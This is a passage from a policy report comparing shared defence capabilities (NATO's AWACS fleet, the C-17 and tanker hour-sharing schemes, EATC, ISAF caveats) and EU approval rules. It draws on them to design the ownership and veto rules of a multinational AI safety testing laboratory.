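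Member states can come closer to running a shared facility through a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting where companies try out new systems before selling them. Every member state must have one by August 2027, and the amended Act lets several states set one up jointly. Like a joint laboratory, a joint sandbox would need agreement on staff, money and access to data. But it exists to help companies bring products to market, and companies choose whether to enter, so it is poorly suited to finding dangers that a developer would prefer not to uncover.

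### Refusing a product that the assessors accept

The EU's answer depends on the product and on its use.

| Product or use | May one state refuse although assessors found no unacceptable risk? | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|
| Growing a modified crop | Yes, for reasons that don't contradict the assessment | The state |
| Selling an approved modified food or feed | Only provisionally, if a serious risk is evident | The EU |
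| High-risk AI system under national supervision | Yes, if the authority still finds a risk | The Commission |
| AI system built by the developer of its model | No, but the state can ask the AI Office to act | The AI Office |
| General-purpose AI model | No | The Commission |
| Exclusively military or national security use of AI | Yes | The state |

The third row comes from Article 82 of the AI Act. A national authority may find that a high-risk system meets every requirement and still endangers people's health, safety or rights, or another public interest. It can then order the company to remove the danger. The Commission decides whether the order was justified. The state can therefore disagree with a favourable assessment, but only by showing a risk that the assessment missed or the rules didn't cover.

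Under the crop directive, a government may refuse a crop to protect its landscape or its organic farmers, but it may not claim that the crop is more dangerous than EFSA found. The AI Act has no comparable list of reasons unrelated to safety. For example, it gives a government no ground to keep a safe and compliant chatbot off its market to protect its national language.

The crop rule has an advantage for a shared laboratory because a government can say no without attacking the assessors, so the joint findings keep their authority with the other members. But a government that privately distrusts the safety assessment has to present its objection as farming policy, and the assessors never hear the real reason. The AI Act brings the disagreement about risk into the open, but the state has to win the argument to keep its ban.

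The difference exists partly because harm from an AI model crosses borders far more easily than harm from a crop. Pollen from a Spanish maize field is unlikely to affect Austria, so Austria loses little by tolerating Spain's choice. The law therefore places decisions about AI models at EU level, and a worried government depends on the Commission's judgement. If the Commission decided that a developer had done enough to prevent cyberattacks, the government could still forbid its public waterworks to use the model, but could not keep it off the national market.

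## NATO's jointly owned radar aircraft

The EU's member states share the work of judging crops and AI models, but none holds a share in a laboratory. Sixteen NATO members, by contrast, jointly own 14 radar aircraft, which fly from Geilenkirchen in western Germany with crews from several countries. An owner that objects to a mission can try to block it for everyone, or let it go ahead and withdraw its own crew members, and Germany has done both.

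### Who owns the fleet and who commands it

The Airborne Warning and Control System, or AWACS, is a Boeing 707 with a rotating radar dome on its back. NATO wanted it in the 1970s because attacking aircraft had begun to fly too low for radar on the ground to detect them in time. From 30,000 feet, one AWACS covers an area about the size of Poland, according to NATO's *AWACS* (2026). Three people fly the aircraft, which has no weapons, and about 12 more work in the cabin, where they track aircraft and ships and direct allied fighters.

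In December 1978 NATO's defence ministers approved the purchase of 18 aircraft. The whole programme cost $4.1 billion, including new bases and improvements to 40 ground radar sites. NAPMA's *NATO Airborne Early Warning and Control Programme* (2021), a booklet by the agency that manages the fleet, calls this prohibitively expensive for any single nation. That is an exaggeration for the United States, which has its own AWACS fleet, but it was probably true for most of the other 12 founders.

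The AWACS fleet is one of the few things that NATO itself owns and operates, since most aircraft that fly for NATO belong to individual countries. The participating states run the programme through a board on which each has one member. The board meets at least twice a year and decides on upgrades, contracts and money. Britain has only limited membership because it contributed its own aircraft instead of buying into the common ones. In earlier years it could vote only on matters that affected it financially.

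NATO's air command at Ramstein, not the board, orders missions on behalf of the Supreme Allied Commander Europe, the alliance's senior military commander. German and American generals take turns leading the force. The North Atlantic Council decides by consensus of all 32 allies whether NATO will take part in an operation. Any ally can therefore block a mission, and half of them own no part of the fleet.

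The Council can reach consensus more easily through its silence procedure, in which the secretary general circulates a proposal with a deadline and it passes unless a government objects in time. NATO's *IBAN Audit Reports on the 2023 Financial Statements* (2024) passed this way, with three days for objections. A government that merely has doubts must break the silence to stop a proposal, which takes more nerve than abstaining. The owners of an AI laboratory could use the same procedure for test plans and budgets. It suits releases less well, because a government that missed the deadline would approve a model by accident.

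### What the members pay and supply

Each participating state pays a percentage that all of them have agreed on, according to NAPMA's *NAPMO Financial Aspects*. These percentages are separate from the formula for NATO's general common funding, under which the United States and Germany have each paid 15.88% since Sweden joined in 2024, according to the German civic education agency bpb. For the AWACS, the United States has usually paid around 40% and Germany between a quarter and a third, though the exact shares have shifted as members joined and left.

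The initial purchase was about a third of the eventual cost. Upgrades cost $1.1 billion in the 1990s and $1.6 billion between 1997 and 2008, and the 16 members are now spending another $1 billion to keep the aircraft useful until 2035. NATO puts the total spent or committed at about $13 billion. Governments pay well in advance, and at the end of 2023 the agency held about $422 million in cash and short-term deposits, while members owed it another $51 million. A government that refuses to join a mission has therefore already paid its share of the upgrades.

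Members also get work for their industries. The 1978 agreement required the agency to check that each country's firms received an agreed share of the contracts. Ten of the 16 members sent representatives to the agency's yearly meeting on the subject in June 2025 (NAPMA, 2025). Olson and Zeckhauser attributed the smaller allies' willingness to pay for depots and pipelines to this kind of private benefit. A shared AI laboratory could offer something similar by spreading its computing contracts among members' firms, though this would make it somewhat less efficient.

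Personnel come from 19 countries, three more than there are full members. In 2021 the headquarters and the Geilenkirchen unit had about 1,400 staff, and 22 multinational crews served in the unit's two operational squadrons. An older NATO poster, from when the fleet had 17 aircraft, lists about 2,900 staff. Germany has traditionally supplied about a third of the military personnel, so the crews depend on it more than on any other European member.

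Britain supplied aircraft with British crews. According to the 2021 booklet, these account for a quarter of the force's yearly output. Britain retired them that year, and their three replacements had not joined the force by July 2026. Contributions in kind are easy to count, but the country that owns them can withdraw them when its budget or plans change.

### Why one country's crews matter so much

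Suppose Germans fill a third of the seats in 22 crews of 15, spread evenly so that each crew has five. If Germany withdraws them, no crew can fly as it is, although two thirds of the people remain. The commander can combine the remaining 220 people into 14 full crews if they have the right mix of skills, but this takes time because they may need to train together. If half of the qualified pilots are German, only 11 crews can fly, however many radar operators remain.

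To be sure of having 22 crews after such a withdrawal, the members would need to start with 33, which is 50% more. If no country supplied more than a fifth of the crews, 28 would be enough. The extra crews are expensive, and the members would also have to spread the scarcest skills across countries.

A Bundestag vote binds only German soldiers, so legally it resembles an own-territory veto, but because the crews are mixed, it affects every aircraft. An AI laboratory would be similarly vulnerable to one country's decision if most of its biology testers came from that country. A good laboratory should have written procedures that let the other owners' staff run the same tests, which would reduce the risk, but red-teaming depends heavily on individual skill.

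Countries that host the bases also have leverage over the fleet. The aircraft use forward bases in Türkiye, Greece and Italy and a smaller site in Norway, all on national installations and each with about 20 permanent staff from the host country. From 2016, NATO's flights in support of the coalition against Islamic State operated from Konya in Türkiye. The owners set common limits on this mission instead of leaving each country to set its own terms. The aircraft stayed over Türkiye or in international airspace, monitored Iraq and Syria from there, and did not direct air strikes. The allies took eight months to get from a decision in principle to the first flight, and many AI models are succeeded by a newer one in less time than that.

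### Turkey in 2003 and the judgment of 2008

In February 2003, with an American invasion of Iraq approaching, Turkey asked its allies for help against a possible Iraqi attack. Belgium, France and Germany at first blocked even the planning, because they thought it would make the war look settled. This general veto held for about a week. The other allies then moved the question to NATO's Defence Planning Committee, where France did not sit, and Belgium and Germany gave way. On 19 February the allies approved the deployment of AWACS aircraft to Turkey.

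Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, had refused to join the invasion of Iraq, according to DW's *Parliamentary Power*, but Chancellor Gerhard Schröder's government provided German soldiers as crew for these flights without asking parliament first. The government considered the flights a routine NATO operation, as JURIST's *Germany constitutional court rules pre-Iraq war flight missions unconstitutional* (2008) reports. The crews were allowed only to watch the war and could take no action affecting Iraqi territory, according to Herkamp's case summary, *Judgment of the Second Senate of 7 May 2008 (AWACS II)*.

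The Free Democrats (FDP), a liberal opposition party, argued that the flights were a military operation. They asked the Federal Constitutional Court for an emergency order letting German soldiers stay in the crews only if the Bundestag voted for it. The Federal Constitutional Court (2003) refused on 25 March, after the invasion had begun, and the flights continued.

The court had already considered a case about this fleet in 1993, when German crews were flying in AWACS aircraft that monitored a no-fly zone over Bosnia. The FDP had challenged its own coalition's decision to take part. The judges let the flights continue, partly because a sudden withdrawal would have damaged the allies' trust. In 1994 they ruled that the government needs the Bundestag's approval for armed deployments.

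Five years after the Turkish flights ended, the Federal Constitutional Court sided with the FDP in its main ruling on them. Its *Judgment of the Second Senate of 7 May 2008* (2008) held that a deployment needs the Bundestag's approval if the circumstances create a "concrete expectation" that German soldiers will become involved in armed conflict, even if they fire nothing themselves. In Turkey, the soldiers were watching for an attack, and their aircraft would have supported the country's air defence if one had come. The court can also fully review whether a particular case meets this test, so the government can't settle the matter by calling a mission routine.

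The ruling came far too late to affect the mission, but it mattered for later ones. A German government that sent crews towards a likely conflict without a vote now knew it would probably lose in court. Allies could learn the rule too, but applying it still requires a forecast about fighting, and two governments can disagree about that in good faith. The owners of an AI laboratory would have the same problem with a rule that required national approval for "dangerous" tests. A list of the tests that need approval would work better, even if it missed some unusual cases.

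### Libya and Afghanistan in 2011

On 17 March 2011 the UN Security Council authorised military action to protect civilians in Libya, where Muammar Gaddafi's forces were attacking rebel-held cities. Germany abstained, together with Russia, China, Brazil and India. When NATO took over enforcement of an arms embargo off the Libyan coast a few days later, Germany withdrew its ships in the Mediterranean from NATO command. It also took 60 to 70 of its soldiers off the AWACS missions there.

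Germany did not use its veto in the North Atlantic Council, so NATO could go ahead. Its refusal was therefore much milder than the one in February 2003. It kept German soldiers out of a war the government did not support, but did not require the other 27 allies to stay out.

The government further softened the refusal by offering crews for Afghanistan instead. AWACS aircraft had begun flying there in January 2011 without German crews, because Berlin had not wanted another mission in the country. On 23 March the cabinet reversed this decision and proposed sending up to 300 soldiers for the Afghan flights, and the Bundestag approved two days later. German crews could then relieve other countries' crews in Afghanistan, freeing those crews to fly over the Mediterranean.

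The aircraft kept flying over Libya. NATO credits the force with commanding and controlling all the alliance's aircraft there, including by giving strike aircraft orders in real time. A NATO brochure of August 2011 lists 17 aircraft, with military personnel from 16 countries, so the commander had many other crews to draw on. Britain, France and the United States also had AWACS aircraft of their own. NATO's summary of the operation doesn't count flights lost or extra hours that others flew, so the effect of the withdrawal is hard to quantify. It certainly strained the force, which was serving two wars at once and had to reorganise its crews during one of them.

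The exchange worked because the same people could do either job. Similarly, laboratory staff who refused to test a model for cyberattacks could take over its medical tests if they had the right skills. This works only if the laboratory has enough different work to swap, which is another reason to give it a broad programme.

### Parliamentary control and the allies' money

Germans who defend the rule regard their armed forces as a parliament's army. They think elected representatives should decide in public whether soldiers go into a conflict, even when the aircraft belong to NATO. The Bundestag's research service wrote in *Parlamentsheer unter exekutivem Befehl* (2008) that the AWACS judgment was a further stage in parliament's growing control over foreign and security policy. In its 1984 and 1987 rulings on American missiles and chemical weapons, the court had still stressed the government's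 freedom to act without parliament.

The objection to these vetoes is that allies paid for the aircraft and planned their defence around them. Dutch and Norwegian taxpayers helped buy a fleet that may lose a third of its personnel if a foreign parliament votes against a deployment, or if a foreign government chooses not to seek its parliament's approval. If allies can't rely on mixed crews, they will buy their own aircraft, and the savings from sharing will disappear. The day before the 2008 judgment, Germany's Christian Democrats proposed considerably reducing the Bundestag's powers over deployments, according to the monthly Blätter.

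Parliament acted quickly in March 2011, approving the Afghan mission in two days, and German law lets the government act first and seek approval afterwards in an emergency. Parliament never voted on a mandate for the fighting in Libya because the government didn't ask it to, and the government's majority would probably have followed it either way. Blaming the Bundestag for the withdrawal is therefore mostly wrong. But without the legal requirement for parliamentary approval, the government might have left the crews in place and said as little as possible, more or less as the 2003 government had done.

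The surprise may have been the most damaging part for allies. They could have accepted a smaller German share of the crews, or a German refusal to fly certain missions, if they had known about it when they assigned the seats. Several governments declared limits on the use of their ground troops before sending them to Afghanistan, so allies at least knew about those limits in advance.

### The Rühe commission

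In 2014 the governing Christian Democrats and Social Democrats set up a parliamentary commission to reconcile the Bundestag's rights with Germany's promises to its allies. Volker Rühe, a former defence minister, chaired it. The opposition Greens and Left Party refused to take part because they suspected it was meant to weaken parliament.

The commission's June 2015 report recommended keeping the requirement for Bundestag approval. It proposed that the government report every year on the multinational forces that depend on German contributions, and that the Bundestag debate the report. Members would then know before a crisis what allies were counting on, and refusing would be politically harder, though still legal. The commission also wanted the law to state more clearly which work in NATO's joint headquarters needed no vote. It did not recommend that the Bundestag approve missions in advance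 for shared units such as the AWACS fleet, although that would have given allies the most certainty.

The coalition introduced a bill based on the report in early 2016, but it lapsed because the Bundestag did not pass it before the 2017 election. The yearly report would have helped allies modestly, and an AI laboratory could do something similar with little effort. Each owner could declare once a year which tests its staff would not run and which results it could not share, and the others could hire or train people to cover the gaps.

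### Replacing the fleet

NATO expects to retire its 14 current radar aircraft soon after 2035. In November 2023 it chose a newer American model, the Boeing E-7 Wedgetail, and planned to buy six. This initial group was meant to prevent a gap rather than replace the whole fleet.

The United States was one of the joint buyers, and its air force also planned to buy the E-7 for itself. In 2025 the Pentagon moved to cancel the air force's order. It doubted that the aircraft would survive in defended airspace, and the price had risen from about $588 million to $724 million each, according to AviationNews.eu's *NATO Rethinks Its New “Eyes in the Sky” After U.S. Pulls Plug* (2025). The American order would have been the largest and would have kept suppliers in business. Washington left the joint programme in July, according to The War Zone's *E-7 Wedgetail Radar Jet Procurement Plans Axed By NATO*.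 In November the Dutch defence ministry announced that the remaining countries would not buy the E-7, because the plan had lost its "strategic and financial basis".

*NATO's Secret Aircraft Acquisition Process After Boeing E-7 Wedgetail Fallout* (2026) reports that sources told Military.com the collapse may have been about more than money. Whatever the reason, one member ended the purchase by withdrawing, without using a veto, although the others could legally have completed it. The effect resembled that of the large owner leaving the ten-owner laboratory, except that the remaining members lost both the American contribution and the American orders that made the aircraft affordable.

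At NATO's summit in Ankara on 7 July 2026, 11 allies announced that they would jointly buy up to ten GlobalEye aircraft from the Swedish company Saab. These carry a Saab radar on a Canadian business jet. Lake (2026), in *Dutch GlobalEye deal leaves big questions unanswered*, compares this group with the owners of the present fleet:

| Position | Countries |
|---|---|
| Own the present fleet and are buying GlobalEye | Belgium, Denmark, Germany, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Norway, Romania |
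| Own the present fleet but are not in the joint purchase | Czechia, Greece, Hungary, Italy, Poland, Portugal, Spain, Türkiye, United States |
| Are buying GlobalEye without a share in the present fleet | Canada, Latvia, Lithuania, Sweden |

Canada was a full member of the AWACS programme as recently as 2012. More importantly, the countries buying the replacement do not include the programme's largest payer or three of the four countries that host its forward sites: Greece, Italy and Türkiye. NATO originally expected the replacement to use the same sites. If it does, those three countries would host the aircraft without owning them, and the buyers would have to offer them some other reason to cooperate.

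On the day of the announcement, Saab (2026) said that it had not yet received a contract or order and would negotiate with NATO's procurement agency. NATO had wanted the first replacements in service by 2031.

Members are also building alternatives to the common fleet. In Ankara, eight allies launched a separate scheme to help countries buy crewed radar aircraft for their own air forces. Denmark, Germany and Sweden belong to both groups, and the other five are Finland, France, Poland, Spain and Türkiye. Since February 2026, NATO has planned to connect its own aircraft with national and multinational ones, drones, satellites and ground radar in one network. The network should make a single refusal less serious, because another country's sensors may cover part of the gap, but it also gives each government an asset it can withhold on its own.

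The Netherlands, which announced the end of the E-7 plan, is part of the joint purchase but also wants its own GlobalEye. In September it signed a letter of intent with Sweden for one aircraft, which would join three Swedish ones in a shared fleet, according to UA.News' *Saab rolls out first GlobalEye aircraft for Sweden* (2026). Dutch personnel would have access to the Swedish aircraft from 2028. The two governments could then fly the four aircraft without waiting for the other allies to agree.

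## Transport and tanker aircraft shared by flying hours

Sweden, the Netherlands and ten other countries already share three Boeing C-17s, large military transport planes that fly from Pápa air base in Hungary. In this programme, the Strategic Airlift Capability (SAC), each country buys a fixed number of flying hours a year. It decides how to use them without the other members' consent, which it would need for a NATO radar mission.

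The Swedish parliament's defence committee set out the case for joining a shared C-17 fleet in *Multilateralt samarbete om strategiska flygtransporter*, a report of May 2008. A C-17 can carry about 70 tonnes, far more than Sweden's own transport aircraft, but Sweden could not afford to buy any alone. Borrowing from another state was unrealistic because every country was short of such aircraft. Sweden also had a share in SALIS, a scheme for chartering Antonov freighters, but those need long, good runways and have no defences against attack. SALIS still gives its members agreed yearly quotas of hours, under a contract that NATO's procurement agency signed in 2021. The members own none of the aircraft, so they are not responsible for maintaining a fleet.

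### What each country buys

SAC's founding memorandum took effect in September 2008 and runs until 2038. The table gives the hours and cost shares from the memorandum's first amendment, as they appear in the Bulgarian government's *Първо изменение на Меморандум за разбирателство*. The last column is each share multiplied by the planned running cost of $133.2 million a year, at 2007 prices.

| Country | Hours a year | Share of purchase | Share of running costs | Planned yearly bill ($ million) |
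|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,000 | 33.3% | 31.6% | 42.1 |
| Sweden | 550 | 16.9% | 17.4% | 23.1 |
| Netherlands | 500 | 15.4% | 15.8% | 21.0 |
| Norway | 400 | 12.3% | 12.6% | 16.8 |
| Romania | 200 | 6.2% | 6.3% | 8.4 |
| Poland | 150 | 4.6% | 4.7% | 6.3 |
| Finland | 100 | 3.1% | 3.2% | 4.2 |
| Bulgaria | 65 | 2.0% | 2.1% | 2.7 |
| Slovenia | 60 | 1.8% | 1.9% | 2.5 |
| Hungary | 50 | 1.5% | 1.6% | 2.1 |
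| Estonia | 45 | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.9 |
| Lithuania | 45 | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.9 |
| Total | 3,165 | 100% | 100% | 133.2 |

The memorandum adds 335 spare hours for contingencies, which brings the total to 3,500. The hours in the table may have changed since, but the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Strategic Airlift Capability C-17* also lists 500 hours for the Netherlands.

Lithuania's 45 hours are 1.42% of the 3,165 total, so it owes about $1.9 million of the annual running cost. It also owed 1.39% of the $1,084 million the members planned to spend on buying and equipping the fleet, or about $15 million. Sweden's share of the purchase was about $184 million.

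Lemkin (2008), a senior US Air Force official, explained to Congress that the United States supplied one aircraft and the partners bought the other two. The amendment values the US-supplied aircraft at $249 million. The members set the American share of the purchase at a third, although the United States has slightly less than a third of the flying hours. If its share had matched its hours, it would have paid about $19 million less.

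Countries don't buy hours in proportion to their size. Poland has more than three times Sweden's population but buys about a quarter as many hours. Sweden's opposition parties noticed that their country had signed up for far more hours than most others, and eight of the committee's 17 members wanted parliament to reject the agreement until the government explained why. The majority accepted that Sweden would keep at least one large and one small mission abroad for a long time. Expected use is a sensible basis for sharing costs, but when the shares are fixed, the only evidence of it is each government's own forecast.

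### Who decides on a flight

SAC's board runs the shared programme. Each state has one vote and decisions are unanimous, so any member can block a change. Members do not vote on each other's flights. According to the Swedish committee, each country decides how to use its hours within the terms of the agreement, and every use must comply with international law.

The wing at Pápa that flies the aircraft can refuse a flight on safety grounds. Its first commander, the American colonel John Zazworsky, let members use the C-17s for almost anything as long as he judged the mission safe for the crew and aircraft, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Team Airlift*. Zazworsky said the wing took no operational direction from NATO, although members could spend their hours on NATO missions (DVIDS's *Colonel Discusses Multinational Airlift Operations* (2009)). This was useful to Finland and Sweden,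 which were not then in NATO. The Swedish government was satisfied that the agreement would not associate either country with the alliance's collective defence.

When two countries want the same aircraft, a flight needed immediately to save lives goes first. After that, the country with the most declared hours has priority. If Sweden and Lithuania both want to move vehicles on the same day, Sweden goes first, but if Lithuania needs to evacuate wounded people, Lithuania does. The largest buyers therefore get priority as well as more hours. A small share is less valuable in a crisis, when several members are likely to want the aircraft at once.

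A member that objects to another's mission can keep its own crew off it. The Swedish committee noted that Sweden could withhold its crew members from flights it could not support under international law or for reasons of security policy. This resembles Germany's withdrawal of its AWACS crews, and could cause the same trouble if one country supplied many of the pilots.

The Strategic Airlift Capability (SAC) depended on American pilots at first. About a year after operations started, only a third of the wing's personnel had extensive experience with the C-17, and every mission still needed an American pilot, according to *Multinational C-17 Finds Full Capability Slow Going* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. Two pilots from other countries were training to command the aircraft. Until enough non-American pilots qualified, the United States could in practice have stopped any flight by withholding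 its pilots, regardless of what the agreement promised about national freedom.

Hungary buys only 50 hours, but it could have another kind of leverage. It owns the base, and NATO (2008) announced that the host nation would certify and register the aircraft. The agreement's published terms describe no host veto over particular missions, but flights from Pápa need a working runway and valid papers.

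In March 2022 Hungary, which hosts the fleet at Pápa, barred weapons deliveries to Ukraine across the two countries' border. A C-17 that left Pápa empty, loaded weapons in Sweden and unloaded them in Poland would not have broken that ban. Because the aircraft pick up their cargo elsewhere, a ban on certain goods crossing the host's territory has little effect on the fleet, but a host that refused to let the aircraft take off would ground them for all twelve members.

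Members have used their hours for different purposes. *Strategic Airlift Capability C-17A Fleet Reaches 20,000 Flight Hours*, published by the Hungarian defence ministry's news site, honvedelem.hu, lists flights connected with Afghanistan, Mali and Lebanon. A member may also use its hours for disaster relief or for EU and UN missions.

### Unused hours and departures

A country that flies less than it declared saves little. The Swedish government told parliament that it would owe most of its yearly payment even if it flew no hours at all. In the amendment, fuel, refuelling in the air, airport services and other costs that rise with flying come to about $25 million of the planned $133 million, or 19%. The largest line is technical support for the aircraft, at $64 million. Going by these figures, if Sweden flew 300 of its 550 hours, or 45% fewer, it would pay only about 8% less.

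Members pay a subscription based on the hours they declare, plus a much smaller charge for the hours they fly. On these figures, an hour costs about $42,000 on average, but flying one more adds only about $7,800. A member that has already paid its subscription has good reason to use up its hours, perhaps on cargo that could have gone by sea.

Members can also trade hours. The U.S. Air Forces in Europe's *NATO forces a step closer to attaining C-17s*, written in 2008 before the aircraft arrived, describes such trading as part of the plan. A country with no mission abroad could recover part of its payment if another member wanted the hours. The Swedish Social Democrats complained that their government had not explained how it would sell any surplus hours.

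Sweden's Left Party warned that a departing state must cover all the direct costs of its withdrawal, and opposed a commitment of nearly 30 years partly for that reason. The rule makes leaving expensive by design, which protects the remaining members. But it also makes governments more cautious about joining, and it could not bind states that had not yet joined.

Italy, Latvia and the Czech Republic joined the negotiations but dropped out before the memorandum took effect. The remaining twelve cut the plan instead of raising everyone's share. The planned purchase cost fell from $1,199 million to $1,084 million, and the yearly running cost from $147 million to $133 million. The gap between 3,500 hours and 3,165 is probably roughly what the three had been expected to buy. Like both cost cuts, it was a little under 10%, so on paper the price of an hour hardly changed.

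In the letter recording the change, the members wrote of "deferral" as well as reduction of expenses, so some of the relief was only a delay. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Croatia in Talks to Join C-17 Partnership* later suggested that a new member might ease the financial pressure left by Italy's withdrawal. The programme still has twelve members. It withstood the loss of a medium-sized buyer before the start far better than NATO's plan for new radar aircraft withstood the American withdrawal in 2025, partly because the United States stayed in the C-17 programme and supplied an aircraft.

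### The tanker fleet at Eindhoven

The countries in the Multinational MRTT Fleet use a similar formula to share the Airbus A330 MRTT, which can refuel other aircraft in flight, carry passengers and cargo, and evacuate patients. NATO owns the aircraft, its procurement agency manages them, and a multinational unit flies them from Eindhoven in the Netherlands and Cologne in Germany.

Luxembourg and the Netherlands started the fleet in 2016, and Belgium, Germany, Norway and the Czech Republic joined later, according to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *NATO tanker fleet now officially deployable anywhere in the world* (2023). The six signed up for a total of 8,900 hours a year. Germany took 5,500, the Netherlands 2,000, Belgium 1,000, Luxembourg 200, and Norway and the Czech Republic 100 each. Germany's share, about 62%, is almost twice the American share in SAC, so the fleet depends much more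 on one member's budget than SAC does.

The members share the cost of buying the aircraft and of the hours they use. The first aircraft arrived in June 2020, and the unit declared itself fully operational in March 2026 with nine aircraft and three more to come. Denmark and Sweden joined in 2025. Aviation Week's *NATO Aerial Refueling Unit Declared Fully Operational* (2026) also names Finland as a new member, but Chomsky (2026), in *NATO Multinational MRTT fleet reaches Full Operational Capability*, counts eight participating nations, excluding Finland.

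The new members' arrival led to an order for two more aircraft, so the existing members did not have to give up flying hours. The unit also plans a third base at Karup in Denmark, according to Airbus' *A330 Multinational MRTT Fleet* (2026). The base would give Denmark a private benefit, as NATO's depots did for their hosts.

The unit expected to have only about 2,800 flying hours available in 2023, less than a third of what its six members had signed up for, because it was still receiving aircraft and training crews. It reserved 800 of those hours for training, according to Shephard Media's *Rising demand for NATO's aerial tanker fleet puts capacity under pressure*. Governments can't use training hours for their own missions, but without that training the unit would soon be unable to fly any. If members paid only for mission hours, the cost of training would have to be hidden in the hourly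 price or paid by someone else.

### Lending aircraft and taking them back

France, Germany, the Netherlands, Belgium, Luxembourg, Spain and Italy place some of their own transport and tanker aircraft under the European Air Transport Command (EATC), which opened at Eindhoven in 2010 and now plans missions for more than 180 aircraft. Each state keeps ownership of its aircraft and gives the EATC commander authority over the aircraft it chooses to place there.

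The Netherlands, for example, might ask the command to move a generator to Mali. The planners look for an aircraft from any of the seven members that is already going that way or has room. The Bundeswehr's *European Air Transport Command* explains that combining flights avoids parallel and empty ones. If a French aircraft carries the generator, the Netherlands owes a service in return, not money. The members exchanged more than 20,000 flying hours this way between 2010 and 2015, according to EATC (2016). That averages roughly as many hours per year as the C-17 members declare for their whole fleet, although EATC's aircraft are mostly smaller.

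A state in the European Air Transport Command can take back authority over its aircraft at any moment and can enforce its national caveats. Each country has a senior representative on the command's staff who can stop a use of its aircraft. Military Technology's *EATC* (2021) calls these officers "red card holders". When Italy joined in December 2014 with 31 aircraft, its air force kept the right to regain control whenever national needs required it.

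There appears to be no published count of revocations. The command reports missions, passengers and cargo, and EATC (2026) counts 964 refuelling missions by 41 aircraft in 2025, but none of these figures separates out revocations. Even a low count would not show that members rarely object, because a planner who knows that a country will object to a destination will choose another country's aircraft, and the representative never has to show the card.

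The right to take aircraft back probably explains why seven governments with very different foreign policies could agree to join, since they give up little freedom by doing so. But a crisis affecting all seven would give each of them a reason to recall its aircraft at the same time. The command is therefore better at saving money in ordinary years than at guaranteeing aircraft in a crisis. SAC's members have a firmer claim to aircraft because they own their hours jointly and no single government can recall a C-17.

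### What paying for hours leaves out

A government cannot easily free-ride on the C-17 hours its allies buy, the way it can on a deterrent or a published test report. While Norway is using an aircraft, no other country can use it, and the wing does not have to fly for a country that has bought no hours.

The small members depend on the large ones. The United States, Sweden, the Netherlands and Norway declare 2,450 of the 3,165 hours. The other eight together declare 715, too few to fill one aircraft at the planned 1,000 hours each. They pay the same yearly price per hour as the large members, so they aren't free-riding. If all eight left and the fixed costs stayed the same, the four large members would pay about 24% more per hour.

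Governments can still free-ride by declaring fewer hours than they expect to need. A state that expects to need 150 hours in a bad year may declare 45 and hope to buy or borrow the rest from others. SAC limits this by setting a minimum, which the amendment appears to put at 45 hours, the amount Estonia and Lithuania each buy. It also divides the 335 contingency hours in proportion to each member's cost share, so Lithuania can use fewer than five of them. A member that uses these hours pays only the cost of the flying, about a fifth of the full price, because all members' subscriptions already cover the rest.

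A share of annual flying hours also doesn't guarantee an aircraft on a given day. There are only three aircraft, and maintenance will often keep at least one on the ground. The planners at Pápa were meant to leave gaps in the schedule for emergencies. Every member pays for those gaps, but only the countries that have emergencies benefit. Members with similar risks may find that fair over time, as with insurance. A country that rarely sends people abroad would still pay in proportion to its hours but seldom use the gaps.

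The base needs money regardless of how many hours the members fly. The purchase plan set aside $13.4 million for Pápa, and the running budget about $1 million a year. In 2010 the members opened a parking area for the C-17s that cost about €2.8 million. They later agreed to pay jointly for a cargo building costing more than €10 million, according to Shephard Media's *Shifting demand for Strategic Airlift Capability drives base expansion*. That is about as much as ten years of the planned running budget for the base. Hungary gains most from such work because the buildings are on a Hungarian military airfield and will remain there if the programme ends.

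Accidents also needed a separate arrangement. A second amendment, which Romania signed in October 2020, created a common fund for urgent costs after an aircraft incident, including the protection of cargo and passengers (Stiripesurse's *Bill ammends Strategic Airlift Capability MoU*). By then the members had been flying together for 11 years. An accident on one country's mission could damage an aircraft that all twelve rely on, and the hourly formula has no obvious way to divide that loss.

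Replacing the aircraft is the largest cost the subscriptions don't cover. The running budget includes $4 million a year for major modifications. Over its 26 years that comes to $104 million, less than half the 2007 price of one C-17. Boeing stopped making the aircraft in 2015. Jennings's *SAC to decide on extending Heavy Airlift Wing* reported that in 2020 the members were discussing whether to extend the memorandum beyond 2038 and add other aircraft types. A government that had flown all its hours by 2038 could leave then without paying towards the next fleet.

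## National limits on troops in Afghanistan and the EU battlegroups

A government that dislikes another member's C-17 flight can keep its own crew at home and lose little, but troops fighting the same war depend on each other much more. NATO took command of the International Security Assistance Force (ISAF) in Afghanistan in August 2003. Many governments that supplied troops attached caveats limiting their use, but ISAF still fought for more than a decade. The European Union's battlegroups, multinational units of about 1,500 soldiers that rotate on standby, need the consent of every member state to deploy, and none ever has.

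### What the caveats covered

In November 2006 ISAF had about 32,000 troops from 37 countries. Reuters' *Restrictions on NATO troops in Afghanistan* (2006) lists some of the limits on them, based on NATO sources. Germany, Italy and Spain had declined in September to move troops from calm areas to the violent south. Some contingents could not fight in snow, control riots or do certain tasks at night. One government wanted to be consulted before its troops went within a kilometre of the Pakistani border, and another would not let other countries' soldiers travel in its aircraft. Governments also promised ISAF flying hours "subject to availability", and commanders who asked for them often heard that no aircraft was available.

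A caveat covers situations that a government has foreseen. For other situations, each contingent had an officer who held its "red card" and could refuse an order, like the national representatives at the European Air Transport Command. The opening chapter of *NATO at War* (2014), by David Auerswald and Stephen Saideman, gives an example from Kosovo in June 1999. Wesley Clark, the American general who commanded NATO's forces in Europe, ordered British troops to block the runways at Pristina airport to stop Russia from reinforcing a unit there. The British general Mike Jackson refused. Clark appealed to the head of the British armed forces, without success.

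Governments normally told NATO about their written caveats. *Comparing Caveats* (Saideman and Auerswald, 2012) also describes unwritten ones that came to light only in a crisis, and "soft" ones that officers imposed on themselves to avoid a political row at home. More than one senior commander called the unstated kind "insidious". Similarly, managers of an AI laboratory could not plan around staff who quietly avoided certain tests.

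### Counting them

James Jones, the second NATO commander after Clark, said in 2006 that he wanted to eliminate 50 main caveats. Saideman and Auerswald put the known total at between 50 and 80, based on statements by two NATO generals in 2006 and 2008. In December 2009, when ISAF had about 71,000 troops from 42 countries, the Congressional Research Service's *NATO in Afghanistan* reported that almost half of those troops served under some caveat. Jens Ringsmose, a Danish political scientist quoted in Jacobson's *U.S. had some success in curbing restrictions* (2013), estimated that about a third of the contributing countries formally had no caveats.

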